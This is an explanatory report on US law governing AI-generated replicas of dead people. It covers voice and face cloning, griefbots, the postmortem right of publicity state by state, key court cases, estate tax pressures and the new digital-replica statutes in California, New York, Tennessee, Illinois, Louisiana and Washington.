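# Likeness Rights and Consent for AI Depictions of the Dead

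## What synthetic depictions of the dead are, and which laws touch them

A synthetic depiction of a dead person is a computer-generated image, recording, video or chatbot that imitates them. It may have the person play a new film role, sing a new song or give opinions on events that happened after their death. Lawyers usually call the imitation a digital replica if it is realistic enough to pass for the person. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) uses that term for any video, image or audio recording that has been digitally created or altered to "realistically but falsely depict an individual". The definition covers both authorized and unauthorized replicas, whether or not they were made with AI.

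No single US law governs who may permit or forbid a synthetic depiction of a dead person. The closest is the right of publicity, which comes mostly from state law and lets people control certain uses of their name, image, voice or other marks of identity. In a little over half the states, this right can survive death and pass to a rights holder, such as an executor, an heir, a trust or a company that bought it. Copyright, trademark, defamation and privacy law each cover some depictions too, but legislatures and courts developed them for other purposes, and many depictions fall outside all of them.

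### How software copies a voice or a face

Developers first train a model on recordings of many speakers so that it learns how speech works in general. To copy a new voice, a user supplies a short clip. The software reduces the clip to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents what distinguishes that voice from others. The model then uses the embedding to generate speech in a matching voice from any text the user types. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes a system that uses both an embedding and the encoded clip itself to put a chosen voice into a generated video. The clip can be very short because it only has to supply what is particular to the speaker. According to *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026), current models need only seconds of audio and no further training on the person. Systems that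 copy faces work in much the same way. The system in *MegaAvatar* (2026) takes a reference image and a separate numerical description of the face, which helps keep the features consistent between frames. The one in *AudioLift* (2026) makes a talking three-dimensional head from a single portrait and a soundtrack.

Voice clones fool many listeners. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 speakers with a commercial tool, using each speaker's answers to two prompts. When listeners heard a real clip followed by a clone of the same speaker, they judged both to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. A separate group heard single clips and recognized the clones as artificial only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic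 but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used around four minutes of recordings per speaker to produce clones that could sound as real as human voices. Both studies used modern recordings of ordinary speakers. A worn tape from the 1950s would give a model less to work with, and a widow may notice flaws in a clone of her husband's voice that a stranger would miss, but neither study tested these cases.

### Four kinds of depiction

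Depictions of the dead differ in who makes them, why, and with whose permission. The licensed film performance is the most orderly kind. In the forthcoming *As Deep as the Grave*, an AI-generated Val Kilmer plays Father Fintan, a Catholic priest. The filmmakers, brothers Coerte and John Voorhees, had cast Kilmer in the part, but throat cancer kept him from filming it, and he died in 2025. They then worked with his family and estate, according to GeekTyrant's *AI-Generated Val Kilmer Takes Center Stage in New Clip* (2026). The replica is on screen for nearly an hour of the three-hour film and was made using archive images, voice recordings and family material, as Sempere (2026) reported in *As deep as the grave*. Kilmer had signed on to the film and his estate gave permission for the likeness, according to 94.5 The Buzz's *Val Kilmer Returns to the Screen With AI in an Upcoming Movie* (2026).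 These are separate permissions, since agreeing to act a part is not obviously the same as agreeing that a replica may act it.

A stranger can make an unlicensed clip of a dead person without involving the estate or signing a contract, and for very little money. In 2025, users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, made many such clips of Martin Luther King Jr. and other dead public figures. Such imitations predate Sora. During the 2024 Super Bowl, supporters of Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign ran an advertisement that mimicked his uncle, President John F. Kennedy, and it drew an outcry.

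A griefbot is a chatbot, voice or avatar that imitates a particular dead person for the people who knew them. The futurist Ray Kurzweil made one of his father, Fred, and called it Fredbot. It answers the family's questions only with exact quotations from letters and other papers Fred left (Morris and Brubaker, *Generative Ghosts*, 2024), so it can't invent sentences for him, though it may still quote him out of context. Morris and Brubaker use the term "generative ghost" for AI agents that can produce new sentences, for instance by answering in character about current events. These sentences are attributed speech, meaning new words presented as if the dead person were saying them. CBS News reported in *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* (2026) that startups now build such simulations from emails, photos and voice recordings.

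The last kind is reconstruction for teaching or documentaries. The Musée d'Orsay in Paris, for example, hired a start-up to build a chatbot of Vincent van Gogh from his writings. Van Gogh died in 1890, so nobody alive mourns him, and the main worry is that visitors may be misled about what he thought.

Some projects do not fit neatly into one of these categories. In early 2024, gun-control activists used AI to re-create the voices of people killed in shootings, with messages to US legislators that the victims never spoke. This was political advocacy, which is not much like a film role or a private griefbot.

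### The parties

The Kilmer film is an unusually simple case because the actor had wanted the part, the production company asked permission, and his estate agreed. Another of Morris and Brubaker's examples is more complicated. After her best friend Roman died in an accident, the engineer Eugenia Kuyda trained a neural network on text messages he had sent her and released the resulting bot to the public through social media and app stores. Kuyda was not a relative and did not represent his estate, the messages were private, and Roman's friends and family had mixed reactions to the bot.

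The dead person may have left instructions, though most people so far have not. If the law grants a right of publicity that survives death, called a postmortem right, the rights holder controls it. Relatives who don't hold that right often feel most strongly about a depiction but have the weakest legal position. The maker decides what the replica does and says. Morris and Brubaker sort makers by their tie to the dead: the person represented, who builds a "first-party" ghost while alive; family and friends; parties with a financial link, such as employers and estates; and people with no connection. Any maker other than the person represented may act with that person's authority, given in a will for example, or without it.

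The maker of a depiction usually relies on two companies, an AI provider that supplies the model and a platform that hosts the finished clip. The choice of which company to complain about matters because, as the Copyright Office notes, courts have declined to hold several online intermediaries liable under state publicity law where they served as "mere conduits". The audience also has an interest in knowing whether the dead person really said the words, which falls largely under consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission told the Copyright Office that a replica that deceives consumers may count as an unfair or deceptive practice, regardless of the family's view.

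### Five bodies of law

The right of publicity is meant to stop others from profiting from a person's identity without permission, so many state laws cover only commercial uses such as advertising, endorsements and merchandise.

Copyright protects the photograph, film or sound recording used to build a replica, but not the face or voice in it. "A voice is not copyrightable," a federal appeals court wrote in 1988, when the singer Bette Midler sued Ford over an imitation of her singing in a commercial. A replica made from an old film can therefore require permission from both the studio that owns the footage and the estate that controls the actor's likeness. *Digital Resurrection* (Arndt, 2026) explains that most actors' contracts from before the AI era dealt with reuse of recorded performances but rarely addressed new ones synthesized from old material. Studios may argue that owning the footage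 lets them manipulate it, and estates may find nothing in the contract that clearly lets them refuse.

Trademark law protects against confusion about who made or endorsed a product. The main federal statute, the Lanham Act, also covers false endorsement, which includes some commercials with lookalikes and soundalikes. A person's likeness does not ordinarily function as a trademark, though a particular image may. In a 1981 case brought by Elvis Presley's estate, a federal court in New Jersey rejected the claim that Presley's likeness in general was a mark, but thought that a picture of him in a characteristic jumpsuit, holding a microphone, probably was one. Such a mark survives the person's death as long as someone keeps using it in trade.

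Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. US common law generally does not allow claims for defaming someone who has died, on the theory that a falsehood cannot injure the dead.

American courts recognize four kinds of privacy violation: intruding on someone's seclusion, disclosing private facts, placing someone in a false light, and appropriating a name or likeness. The traditional rule is that privacy rights end at death because the dead have no feelings to hurt. *Postmortem Privacy*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, shows that courts have always applied this rule less consistently than they state it. The largest exception is appropriation, the branch from which the right of publicity grew. In 1977 the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US common law, accepted that an appropriation claim might survive death because it resembled a claim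 for harm to property, and property passes to heirs. For the other exceptions, the article focuses on relatives who sue over their own injuries. Vanessa Bryant recovered roughly $30 million over the taking and circulation of photographs from the crash that killed her husband, the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and their daughter. Cases like hers mostly concern real images of the body, and it is uncertain whether a court would extend them to a synthetic video of the same person alive and talking.

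### A cloned voice sings a new song

A stranger can make a new song in a dead singer's voice from a short clip of their singing, lyrics and a score. *SoulX-Singer* (Qian, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents a freely available model for this task, trained on more than 42,000 hours of singing. The model matches each syllable to its note and predicts a spectrogram (a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time) in the voice of the clip. A second program turns the spectrogram into audio. Qian and colleagues tested the model on 50 singers who were absent from its training data, so the dead singer need not have been in it either. The stranger could also sing the song and use the voice conversion method in *HQ-SVC* (Bai, Geng and colleagues, 2025) to replace the sound of their voice with the dead singer's while keeping the melody.

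Something close to this has happened to living artists. "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song with cloned vocals of Drake and The Weeknd, drew over fifteen million views on social media before it was removed from streaming services. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*, two living voice actors alleged that Lovo had made and sold clones of their voices, and Judge Oetken (2025) considered each of their legal theories. He was deciding a motion to dismiss, so the ruling addresses which claims the law allows, and the alleged facts remain unproven. It is still the best available guide to how a court would treat the stranger's song.

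Copyright offers little protection here. The stranger wrote the song, so no other songwriter has a claim. The owner of the singer's old recordings has rights only in the actual sounds on them, because section 114(b) of the Copyright Act expressly lets others imitate those sounds in a new recording. The Copyright Office thinks that ingesting copyrighted recordings to produce a replica may infringe, but Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) reports that the court in *Lovo* dismissed the claim over using the actors' voices to train the model. Even if such a claim succeeded, it would belong to whoever owns the recordings, which is often a record company and not the family.

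Trademark law would help if the stranger sold the track as a lost recording or used it to advertise something. An honestly labeled track would not confuse listeners. According to Skadden, the *Lovo* court went further and held that a voice clone creates no false association under the Lanham Act unless someone uses it to endorse or promote a product or service.

If the lyrics have the singer confess to a crime that never took place, a living singer could sue for defamation and, in most states, for false light. The estate of a dead singer generally can do neither. According to *Postmortem Privacy*, courts have routinely denied false light claims for the dead, even when a misleading portrait exposed the surviving family to ridicule. One federal appeals court, applying Florida law, suggested that close relatives might sue over an "egregious" portrayal, but it rejected a claim by a ship captain's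 daughters over their father's depiction in a film about his death at sea. This is probably the largest gap in legal protection against falsely attributed speech, since the most damaging thing a replica can do is say something false about the person it imitates.

That leaves the right of publicity, which fits best. The *Lovo* court let the New York publicity claim proceed and treated a voice clone as a recognizable representation of a person's identity, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (2025). The court rejected Lovo's argument that New York's recent amendment on digital replicas of the dead showed that the statute did not cover the living. The actors' contract and consumer protection claims also survived, as Tushnet (2025) noted in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*. The dead singer's estate would have no contract claim, since the stranger never dealt with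 the estate.

The estate's publicity claim can still fail at several points. The singer may have had a permanent home in a state where the right ends at death. If the stranger posts the song for free and advertises nothing, a law limited to commercial use may not apply, and some statutes exempt musical works. The stranger could also argue that section 114(b) permits soundalike recordings and so overrides any state law that forbids them. The Copyright Office rejects that argument, and the federal appeals court rejected it in Midler's case and in one that the singer Tom Waits brought. But in 2008 a federal court in Michigan accepted a version of it in a case about a band's "distinctive sound" in a video game. The claim also belongs to whoever holds the right. If the estate has sold the postmortem right to a company that approves of the song, the singer's children generally have no publicity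 claim.

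## The right of publicity after death in US states

In 1953 a federal appeals court decided *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum*, a dispute between two chewing gum companies over photographs of baseball players. One company had bought the exclusive right to print a player's picture, but it could enforce that purchase only if the player had a right he could sell. Privacy law did not give him one, because it protected his feelings, which he could not transfer to anyone else. The court therefore recognized a separate right in the commercial value of a person's picture and called it a "right of publicity". The players were alive, so the court did not need to decide whether the right survived death. But a right that a person can sell resembles property, which heirs can inherit, and American courts disagreed for the next thirty years over whether heirs could inherit this right too.

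### Dracula, Elvis Presley and Martin Luther King Jr.

Bela Lugosi played Count Dracula in Universal's 1931 film and died in 1956. From 1960 Universal signed about fifty agreements licensing his likeness in the role for pencil sharpeners, soap, drink stirrers and other merchandise. His widow and son sued, and a trial judge awarded them about $53,000. In *Lugosi v. Universal Pictures* (1979), the Supreme Court of California reversed the award, four to three.

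The majority accepted that Lugosi could have built a business on his likeness while he was alive, and that his heirs might then have inherited the business, but held that they could not inherit the mere opportunity to build one. It reasoned that whether to trade on one's fame is a personal decision, and that some people decline for reasons of taste or because they don't want to be bothered. In the majority's view, Lugosi could assign the right but not leave it to his family, because assigning it is a way of exercising it, whereas heirs who exploit what he left alone are not exercising any choice of his. The judges also worried about claims by remote descendants of historical figures, and thought the legislature should choose a cut-off.

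Chief Justice Bird's dissent has had more influence than the majority opinion. She argued that fame often takes years of work, that a right of publicity is worth little if its owner can't transfer it, and that no policy justified treating it differently from other intangible property when its owner dies. She would have ended the right fifty years after death, when copyright then expired. By that time, she thought, a person's identity has become part of history and no descendant should control it.

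Presley, unlike Lugosi, had sold the rights in his name and likeness while he was alive, to Boxcar Enterprises in exchange for royalties. Two days after he died in 1977, Boxcar sold a license to Factors Etc. for $150,000. A Memphis non-profit then raised money for a bronze statue of Presley and gave an eight-inch pewter copy to anyone who donated $25 or more. Factors asked for an injunction. No Tennessee court had ruled on whether such rights survive death. Judge Merritt (1980), writing for the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, therefore decided the question largely on policy grounds in *Memphis Development Foundation v. Factors Etc., Inc.*

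Merritt doubted that people work harder because their heirs might license their faces. In his view, they work for success, respect and money in their own lifetimes. Fame also depends on luck, the press and the public, so he thought it odd to hand it permanently to a few individuals. Heirs do not inherit a dead person's job, title or friendships, and they cannot sue over damage to the person's reputation. Merritt put fame in the same class, as "an attribute from which others may benefit but may not own". Presley's contracts did not change his view, because they showed that Presley knew what his image was worth, but not that the public would gain from a monopoly after his death.

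In *Martin Luther King, Jr. Center v. American Heritage Products*, Justice Hill (1982) wrote for the Supreme Court of Georgia that the right of publicity survives death. King had never sold his image for merchandise. A plastics manufacturer offered a bust of him for $29.95, of which 90 cents was to go to the King Center, although the Center had refused to take part. One of Hill's reasons was that if the right ended at death, a buyer would pay less for it during the celebrity's life, since an early death could wipe out the investment.

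In his other main argument, Hill answered the *Lugosi* majority more directly. Some courts had held that a right survives only if its owner exploited it while alive. Hill pointed out that this rule would protect entertainers who signed contracts for bubble gum cards and T-shirts, but not a minister who avoided such contracts because he thought they would harm his ministry. King's choice not to sell his image did not give strangers permission to sell it. Justice Weltner agreed that the King family had a claim but wanted to base it on unjust enrichment, an older doctrine that covers money a defendant cannot keep in good conscience. He thought the new right was dangerously open-ended because "financial gain" also covers a schoolchild who wins $25 for a bust of King.

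I find no way to reconcile these opinions on their reasoning, and legislatures did not try.

In 1984, Tennessee's lawmakers responded to the Sixth Circuit with a statute that gave every individual, "living or dead", a property right in their name and likeness. Presley's estate had lobbied for it, according to Rowe's *The Wonder of Two*. Three years later, a Tennessee appeals court also found an inheritable right in the state's common law. California's legislature took up the invitation in *Lugosi* and passed its own statute in 1984, at first with the fifty-year term Bird had proposed.

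### Coverage, uses, heirs and terms

Some statutes cover everyone, while others cover only people whose identity had commercial value. California originally required that value to exist at death. After a seller put the names of soldiers killed in Iraq on antiwar T-shirts, the state extended its law in 2010 to people whose identity became valuable because they died, as Fennimore recounts in *Reconciling California's Pre, Post, and Per Mortem Rights of Publicity*. According to Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026), New York has a similar rule for "deceased personalities" and separately covers "deceased performers". These are people who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for gain or livelihood. A paid wedding singer might therefore qualify as a performer in New York, but a schoolteacher's family would probably have no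 claim.

The traditional statutes are aimed at commercial uses, though some also cover fundraising. Several states have recently added broader rules for digital replicas. Most statutes exempt at least some news and expressive works.

A person can usually transfer the right of publicity by contract, trust or will. Dolly Parton, who died on August 25, 2026, had set up a trust in 1997. *The people now controlling Dolly Parton's business empire* (Matthews, 2026) reports that her professional property was to pass from it to a second trust, which is advised by a company her former manager manages. If her publicity rights also passed to the second trust, her relatives may have little say over a replica of her. Where the dead person made no arrangements, state statutes differ on how many relatives must consent. Florida accepts consent from the surviving spouse or any one of the children, while California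 requires it from people who together hold more than half of the right. California heirs must also register their claim with the state before they can recover damages for a use, which many other states do not require.

State terms run from 10 to 100 years, and lawmakers in several states considered new or longer terms in 2026, according to MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* (2026). The table entries for Wisconsin, Virginia, Florida, Texas, California, Indiana and Oklahoma give the law as of early 2025.

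| State | Who has the right | Term after death | Main source of law and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Living people only | None | Wis. Stat. § 995.50 |
| Georgia | Public figures | No fixed term | Court decisions; no statute |
| Tennessee | Everyone | 10 years, then while commercial use continues | Tenn. Code § 47-25-1104 |
| Virginia | Everyone | 20 years | Va. Code § 8.01-40 |
| Montana | Residents, and people domiciled there at death | 20 years | HB 513, in force since January 1, 2026 |
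| Florida | Everyone | 40 years | Fla. Stat. § 540.08 |
| New York | Performers, and people whose identity had commercial value | 40 years | Civil Rights Law § 50-f; requires New York domicile at death |
| Texas | People whose identity had commercial value at death or gained it later | 50 years | Property Code ch. 26 |
| California | People whose identity had commercial value at death or because of it | 70 years | Civil Code § 3344.1; requires California domicile at death |
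| Washington | Everyone, with a longer term for people whose identity had commercial value | 10 or 75 years | RCW 63.60; domicile does not matter |
| Indiana | People whose identity has commercial value | 100 years | Ind. Code 32-36-1; covers acts in Indiana, whatever the domicile |
| Oklahoma | People whose identity had commercial value at death | 100 years | Okla. Stat. tit. 12, § 1448 |

Tennessee's term is the hardest to determine. Heirs have the exclusive right for ten years, after which anyone who proves two years of non-use can end it, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) explains. The right may last indefinitely if commercial use continues, although Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Tennessee* notes that the statute is not entirely clear. Assuming Tennessee was Parton's permanent home, the ten years end in August 2036.

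Montana's new statute covers computer-generated voices and likenesses, according to Digital Policy Alert. Washington's amendment, which took effect on June 10, 2026, added deceptive digital replicas to the existing statute and reaches some non-commercial uses. The law probably protects only some of the dead, although IP & Media Law Updates' *Washington State Enacts Broad Deepfake Personality Rights Law* describes it as protecting every person, living or dead. Cooley's *Washington State Expands Personality Rights Law to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026) refers to "certain deceased individuals", and the statute's definitions cover ordinary people only if they died in 1988 or later, at least in the 2016 text reproduced in Justia's *RCW 63.60.020 Definitions* (2016).

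### Why the place of death-time domicile matters

A postmortem right usually depends on the law of the state where the person had their permanent home at death. Where the heirs live now, or where a company publishes the replica, often makes no difference. A lot of money can depend on which state that home was in, as in Marilyn Monroe's case.

Marilyn Monroe died in Los Angeles in 1962 with homes in California and New York. In the 2000s the company that held her estate's interests tried to stop others from licensing pictures of her. It lost at first because neither state had recognized a postmortem right in 1962. Rowe explains that a will can pass on only what its maker owns at death, so Monroe had no such right to leave. California's legislature responded in 2007 by declaring that the right had existed all along, even for people who died before the state's statute took effect.

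This helped only if Monroe's permanent home had been in California. Her executor had told courts and tax authorities that it was in New York, which reduced the estate's California tax. In *Milton H. Greene Archives v. Marilyn Monroe LLC* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to let the company claim otherwise forty years later. New York still had no postmortem right in 2012, so the company had no publicity claim.

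Washington's legislature rejected the domicile rule. Its statute, as published by the Washington State Legislature, provides that the right survives death whether or not the law of the person's home state recognizes one, and treats the right as having existed when the person died. The Ninth Circuit considered this approach in *Experience Hendrix v. Hendrixlicensing.com* (2014), which involved a business selling unlicensed Jimi Hendrix merchandise in Washington. Hendrix had died in 1970 while domiciled in New York. The court allowed Washington to apply its own law to the Washington sales because the state had enough connection to the dispute, but it limited the ruling to the "narrow, non-speculative circumstances" before it, according to IP & Media Law Updates.

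The two rulings are compatible because Monroe's company relied on California law, which required a California domicile, while Hendrix's relied on a Washington statute that had no domicile requirement. Georgia may be closer to Washington on this point. In 2012, a federal district court suggested that Georgia's right could cover someone domiciled elsewhere at death, although Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Georgia* notes that the opinion was unpublished.

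Suppose a singer died in the fall of 1981, 45 years ago, leaving an apartment in Manhattan, a house in Los Angeles and a farm outside Nashville. A company wants to use a replica of her in a headphone advertisement, and her children object.

If she was domiciled in New York, her children have no claim under that state's law. The New York statute applies only to people who died on or after May 29, 2021, and its 40-year term would have run out that year anyway. If she was domiciled in California, the right lasts until 2051, because California's statute covers earlier deaths and her voice had commercial value when she died. If she was domiciled in Tennessee, the first ten years ended in 1991. Steady licensing by the family after that would have kept the right in force, but a two-year gap may have given the company a way to end it.

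The company might therefore need to check the singer's old tax returns for evidence of where she lived. Even if they point to New York, the company would be wise to keep the advertisement out of Washington. Because her identity had commercial value, Washington's *RCW 63.60.040* would give her heirs rights for 75 years, until 2056, and *Experience Hendrix* gives them a reasonable argument that the law applies to sales there.

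Malfatti (2025), in the *University of Cincinnati Law Review*, argues that every state should drop the domicile condition. A family's rights would then no longer depend on where the person was domiciled, but the most protective state could set the rule for people with no link to it. IP & Media Law Updates gives the example of a New York filmmaker who re-creates a dead Florida resident in a documentary and distributes it nationally. Washington's law might apply to the film, but it is doubtful that *Experience Hendrix* would support applying it.

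### Reward, waste and autonomy

The oldest justification is that people who work to become famous should be able to leave the proceeds to their families. This is a convincing argument about fairness if one thinks of fame as something the celebrity made, but it is a weak argument about incentives. At 5 percent interest, a dollar due in 70 years is worth about three cents today, so the last decades of California's 70-year term can hardly affect anyone's decision to become a singer. Tennessee's 1984 statute could not have encouraged Presley, who had died seven years earlier. Bird herself thought that support for the immediate family was enough incentive, and her argument does not justify a term of 100 years.

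A second justification is that an image loses value if everyone can use it. Bird pointed out in her *Lugosi* dissent that unlicensed products can reduce the value of an endorsement that someone else has paid for. A single owner can limit how often the image is used and refuse uses that would damage it. AI replicas make this concern more plausible, because a thousand new performances now cost little more than one. But using an image does not deplete it, and the public may gain what the estate loses from wider use. Merritt thought it both fairer and more efficient to leave the memory of the famous open to all. Neither judge had data on whether the public's gain exceeds the estate's loss.

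Autonomy is the justification that best fits synthetic performances. People may care what their face is used to sell and what their voice is used to sing after they die, and Hill's opinion in the King case gives the family a way to enforce a refusal. But most statutes protect the choices of the rights holder, which may differ from the dead person's. A child or a corporate buyer can license what the person turned down. Malfatti proposes deciding disputes over the right according to the values the person held in life. *A Right to Be Left Dead*, an article in the *California Law Review*, also recommends giving weight to instructions in a will. However, it favors some requirement that the person exploited the right while alive, a condition Hill rejected because it would have left King unprotected.

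### Can inheritance force heirs to sell?

Merritt asked in 1980 whether an inheritable right of publicity would be taxable. It is subject to federal estate tax, and critics argue that the tax can push a family into licensing a likeness when it would rather not. The tax is based on the price a willing buyer would pay, whatever the heirs intend to do with the rights. Suppose an appraiser values a singer's publicity rights at $20 million and her other assets have used up the exemption. At the top rate of 40 percent, the heirs owe $8 million on those rights, normally within nine months. If they don't have the cash, licensing a replica is an obvious way to raise it.

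The value of a likeness for estate tax is also hard to predict. Michael Jackson's estate first reported that his image and likeness were worth $2,105 when he died in 2009, while the Internal Revenue Service argued at trial for about $161 million. In *Estate of Jackson v. Commissioner* (2021), the U.S. Tax Court valued them at about $4.15 million, partly because scandal had left him with almost no endorsement income. Heirs who plan for a low valuation but are taxed on a higher one may have to license the likeness quickly to pay the bill.

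Defenders of the right can reply that few families face this problem. The federal exemption is $15 million per person in 2026, and property left to a spouse or a charity is generally free of the tax. However, the exemption will not help many of the biggest stars, whom companies have the most reason to replicate. A legislature could also let people permanently forbid commercial use of their likeness. The heirs would then have less to sell, but it is unsettled how far such a ban would lower the appraisal. A better reply is that abolishing the right would let strangers put the dead person's face in advertisements without asking, which the King family went to court to prevent.

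Tennessee's non-use rule puts similar pressure on heirs, and it has no exemption for modest estates. After the first ten years, a family that turns down every offer for two years can lose the right to refuse later ones. Selling a small line of merchandise would probably prevent this, since under the text in Counsel Stack's *Exclusivity and duration of right* (2026), commercial exploitation by the heirs maintains the right. A family that objects to all merchandise does not have that option.

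## Laws written for digital replicas

For decades, California's postmortem statute required companies to get the heirs' consent before using a dead actor's likeness in merchandise or advertising, but it exempted plays, books, songs, films and television programs made as entertainment. A company therefore needed permission to print the actor's face on a mug, but not to recreate him as the lead in a new film. The exemption did little harm as long as a film about a dead star needed a living actor to play the part, and it kept heirs from charging for every biography.

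The line between merchandise and entertainment was hard to draw well before AI. In 1997 the Ninth Circuit held that California's statute did not stop a company from using Fred Astaire's image in a how-to dance video, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1836* (2024), an analysis of the state's later replica bill. In 1999 the legislature deleted exceptions the court had relied on, but it still allowed the use of a celebrity's likeness in works of art and entertainment.

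That allowance left a gap once films could use digital replicas of dead actors. Peter Cushing, who died in 1994, reappeared in the 2016 Star Wars film *Rogue One*, with another actor supplying the movements. His estate gave permission, but the heirs of a Californian actor would have had no clear right to refuse under the publicity statute. A California Assembly analysis cites the example of James Dean, whom a production cast by digital replica in 2019, 64 years after his death.

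Six states have since passed laws aimed at replicas: New York in 2020, Louisiana in 2022, Tennessee, Illinois and California in 2024, and Washington in 2026. New York rewrote its law in 2025.

### What counts as a replica

California's *AB 1836* (2024) defines a digital replica as a computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as a person's voice or visual likeness. The definition does not depend on whether viewers are fooled. It covers recordings in which the person did not perform, and recordings in which they did but someone materially altered the "fundamental character" of the performance. A producer who gives a dead actor new lines in an old scene may therefore need the heirs' consent. Remastering the scene with the copyright holder's permission does not create a digital replica.

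New York's 2020 law covered a digital replica of a dead performer only if the public was likely to think the rights holder had authorized it. The replica also had to play a fictional character in a scripted film or show, or perform music live. A conspicuous disclaimer in the credits and related advertisements removed liability, so a producer who included one could cast a dead actor over his children's objections. The law did not cover a song in a cloned voice on a streaming service.

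The New York State Senate's *S. 8391* (2025) replaced this with a definition close to California's. It covers replicas in any audiovisual work or sound recording and in live musical performances, and drops the disclaimer defense. The sponsors, quoted by the law firm Golenbock, explained the change by saying that only five years after the first law, "anyone with a smartphone can produce and disseminate digital replicas."

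Washington still applies a deception test to digital replicas. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5886* (2026), a "forged digital likeness" must be indistinguishable from a genuine recording, misrepresent the person's appearance, speech or conduct, and be likely to make a reasonable person think it is real. A prominent AI label could take a clip outside that definition, but it would not necessarily shield an advertiser from liability, because the statute's older protection of voices and likenesses has no deception test.

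Illinois's test is whether a reasonable person would believe that a particular individual's voice or image is "being imitated". Labeling a clip as artificial probably doesn't change the result, since viewers can still tell whom it imitates. Louisiana's law covers only copies so realistic that they can't be distinguished from the performer, and it excludes independently made recordings that merely simulate the voice.

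Tennessee's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (ELVIS Act) adds a definition of "voice" that includes any simulation attributable to a particular individual, but it does not define a replica. Since the definition of "voice" does not mention computers, it could also cover a recording by a human impressionist.

### Whose replicas the laws cover

Tennessee and Illinois protect everyone, famous or not, while California keeps its requirement that the person's identity had commercial value.

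New York's replica rule covers people who regularly performed for pay, and the 2025 amendment narrowed that group. The 2020 law included any "natural person" who fitted that description. The amendment replaced "natural person" with "personality", a term that requires commercial value. A paid wedding singer who could have qualified before must now meet that requirement too. Her heirs could argue that her fees prove her voice had commercial value, but the amendment gives a defendant grounds to dispute it.

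Washington's amended statute still excludes ordinary people who died before 1988 and people whose identity had commercial value who died before 1948. These limits are in its definitions, although its opening states that it applies to all individuals, living and deceased.

Louisiana's law is the oddest of the six. The Louisiana Legislature's *Allen Toussaint Legacy Act* (2022), named after a New Orleans musician who died in 2015, makes most of its rights last up to 50 years after death. But rights in a replica's performance "in audiovisual works" expire when the person dies. A studio can therefore put a dead Louisiana actor in a new film without asking the family, at least under this statute. The exception does not mention sound recordings, so a dead singer's family may still have a claim over a commercially released song if the cloned voice is indistinguishable from the singer's.

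### Commercial use and knowledge

Whether the newer laws cover a stranger who posts a cloned song for free depends on some easily overlooked wording.

Illinois's *Public Act 103-0836* forbids anyone to make a recording available to the general public with actual knowledge that it contains an unauthorized digital replica, even if the purpose is not commercial. A separate paragraph on commercial uses of a dead person's identity sets a term of 50 years. The replica paragraph has no term, so a court would have to decide whether the 50 years apply to it as well.

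New York's amended replica paragraph contains no commercial-use requirement either, although the law firm Lowenstein (2026) summarizes the law as covering "the commercial use" of a replica. Tennessee's ELVIS Act may require commercial use for faces but not for voices. It forbids making a person's "voice or likeness" available to the public without authorization, and its new definition of voice has no commercial limit. But the marked-up statute in Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024) still contains an older definition of "likeness" as the use of an image "for commercial purposes". The statute therefore covers a free song in a dead singer's voice but may not cover a free silent video of her.

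In California, AB 1836 makes a person liable for producing, distributing or making available a replica in an "expressive audiovisual work or sound recording" without consent. But subdivision (o) of the statute still contains a sentence limiting liability to uses on products or in advertising and selling. A defendant could argue that this sentence cancels the new right. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would leave AB 1836 with almost no effect and the purpose of the bill was to cover expressive works. Even so, the legislature would do well to amend the sentence before a studio relies on it.

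Lawyers disagree about whether Washington's law covers non-commercial speech. IP & Media Law Updates describes it as the only law that squarely reaches such speech, and expects a constitutional challenge. Bayard and Vallens (2026) describe it as addressing replicas in "certain commercial contexts". The text supports the narrower reading. A person infringes the right by using a likeness on goods sold in the state, in advertising, or to raise funds or solicit donations. The use need not be for profit, so the law covers a charity's fundraising video, but it does not appear to cover a free clip that sells nothing and asks for no money.

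New York, Tennessee and Illinois require the defendant to know that the use was unauthorized. A person who clones a dead singer without asking anyone for permission will usually know that, so the requirement mainly protects distributors. California's replica clause does not state this requirement. Under its wording, a streaming service that unknowingly buys a film containing a cloned voice could owe damages in California but not in New York.

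### Exemptions

The laws that cover films generally distinguish between a replica that portrays the person and one that plays someone else. Louisiana is an exception because it gives heirs no right over film replicas. California permits a replica in a documentary or a historical or biographical work, even with "some degree of fictionalization", unless the maker intends to pass it off as an authentic recording and succeeds. It also permits news, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses. A biographical film about a dead comedian could therefore include a replica of him without consent, but a new buddy comedy that cast the replica as a fictional character would need consent.

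An earlier version of AB 1836 applied these exemptions only "to the extent the use is protected by the First Amendment". The Motion Picture Association objected that filmmakers would then have to win a constitutional argument before benefiting from any exemption, and the bill's author agreed to remove the phrase. Tennessee's statute still has almost the same phrase, so its exemptions may give filmmakers no protection beyond what the Constitution already provides.

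New York narrowed its exemptions in 2025. The earlier law exempted docudramas and biographical works "regardless of the degree of fictionalization", while the new one exempts those "including some degree of fictionalization". A film that invents most of a dead singer's life now has a weaker claim to the exemption. New York also excludes live musical performances from the exemption for performers shown as themselves, so a promoter cannot use it to defend a concert by a replica of a dead singer.

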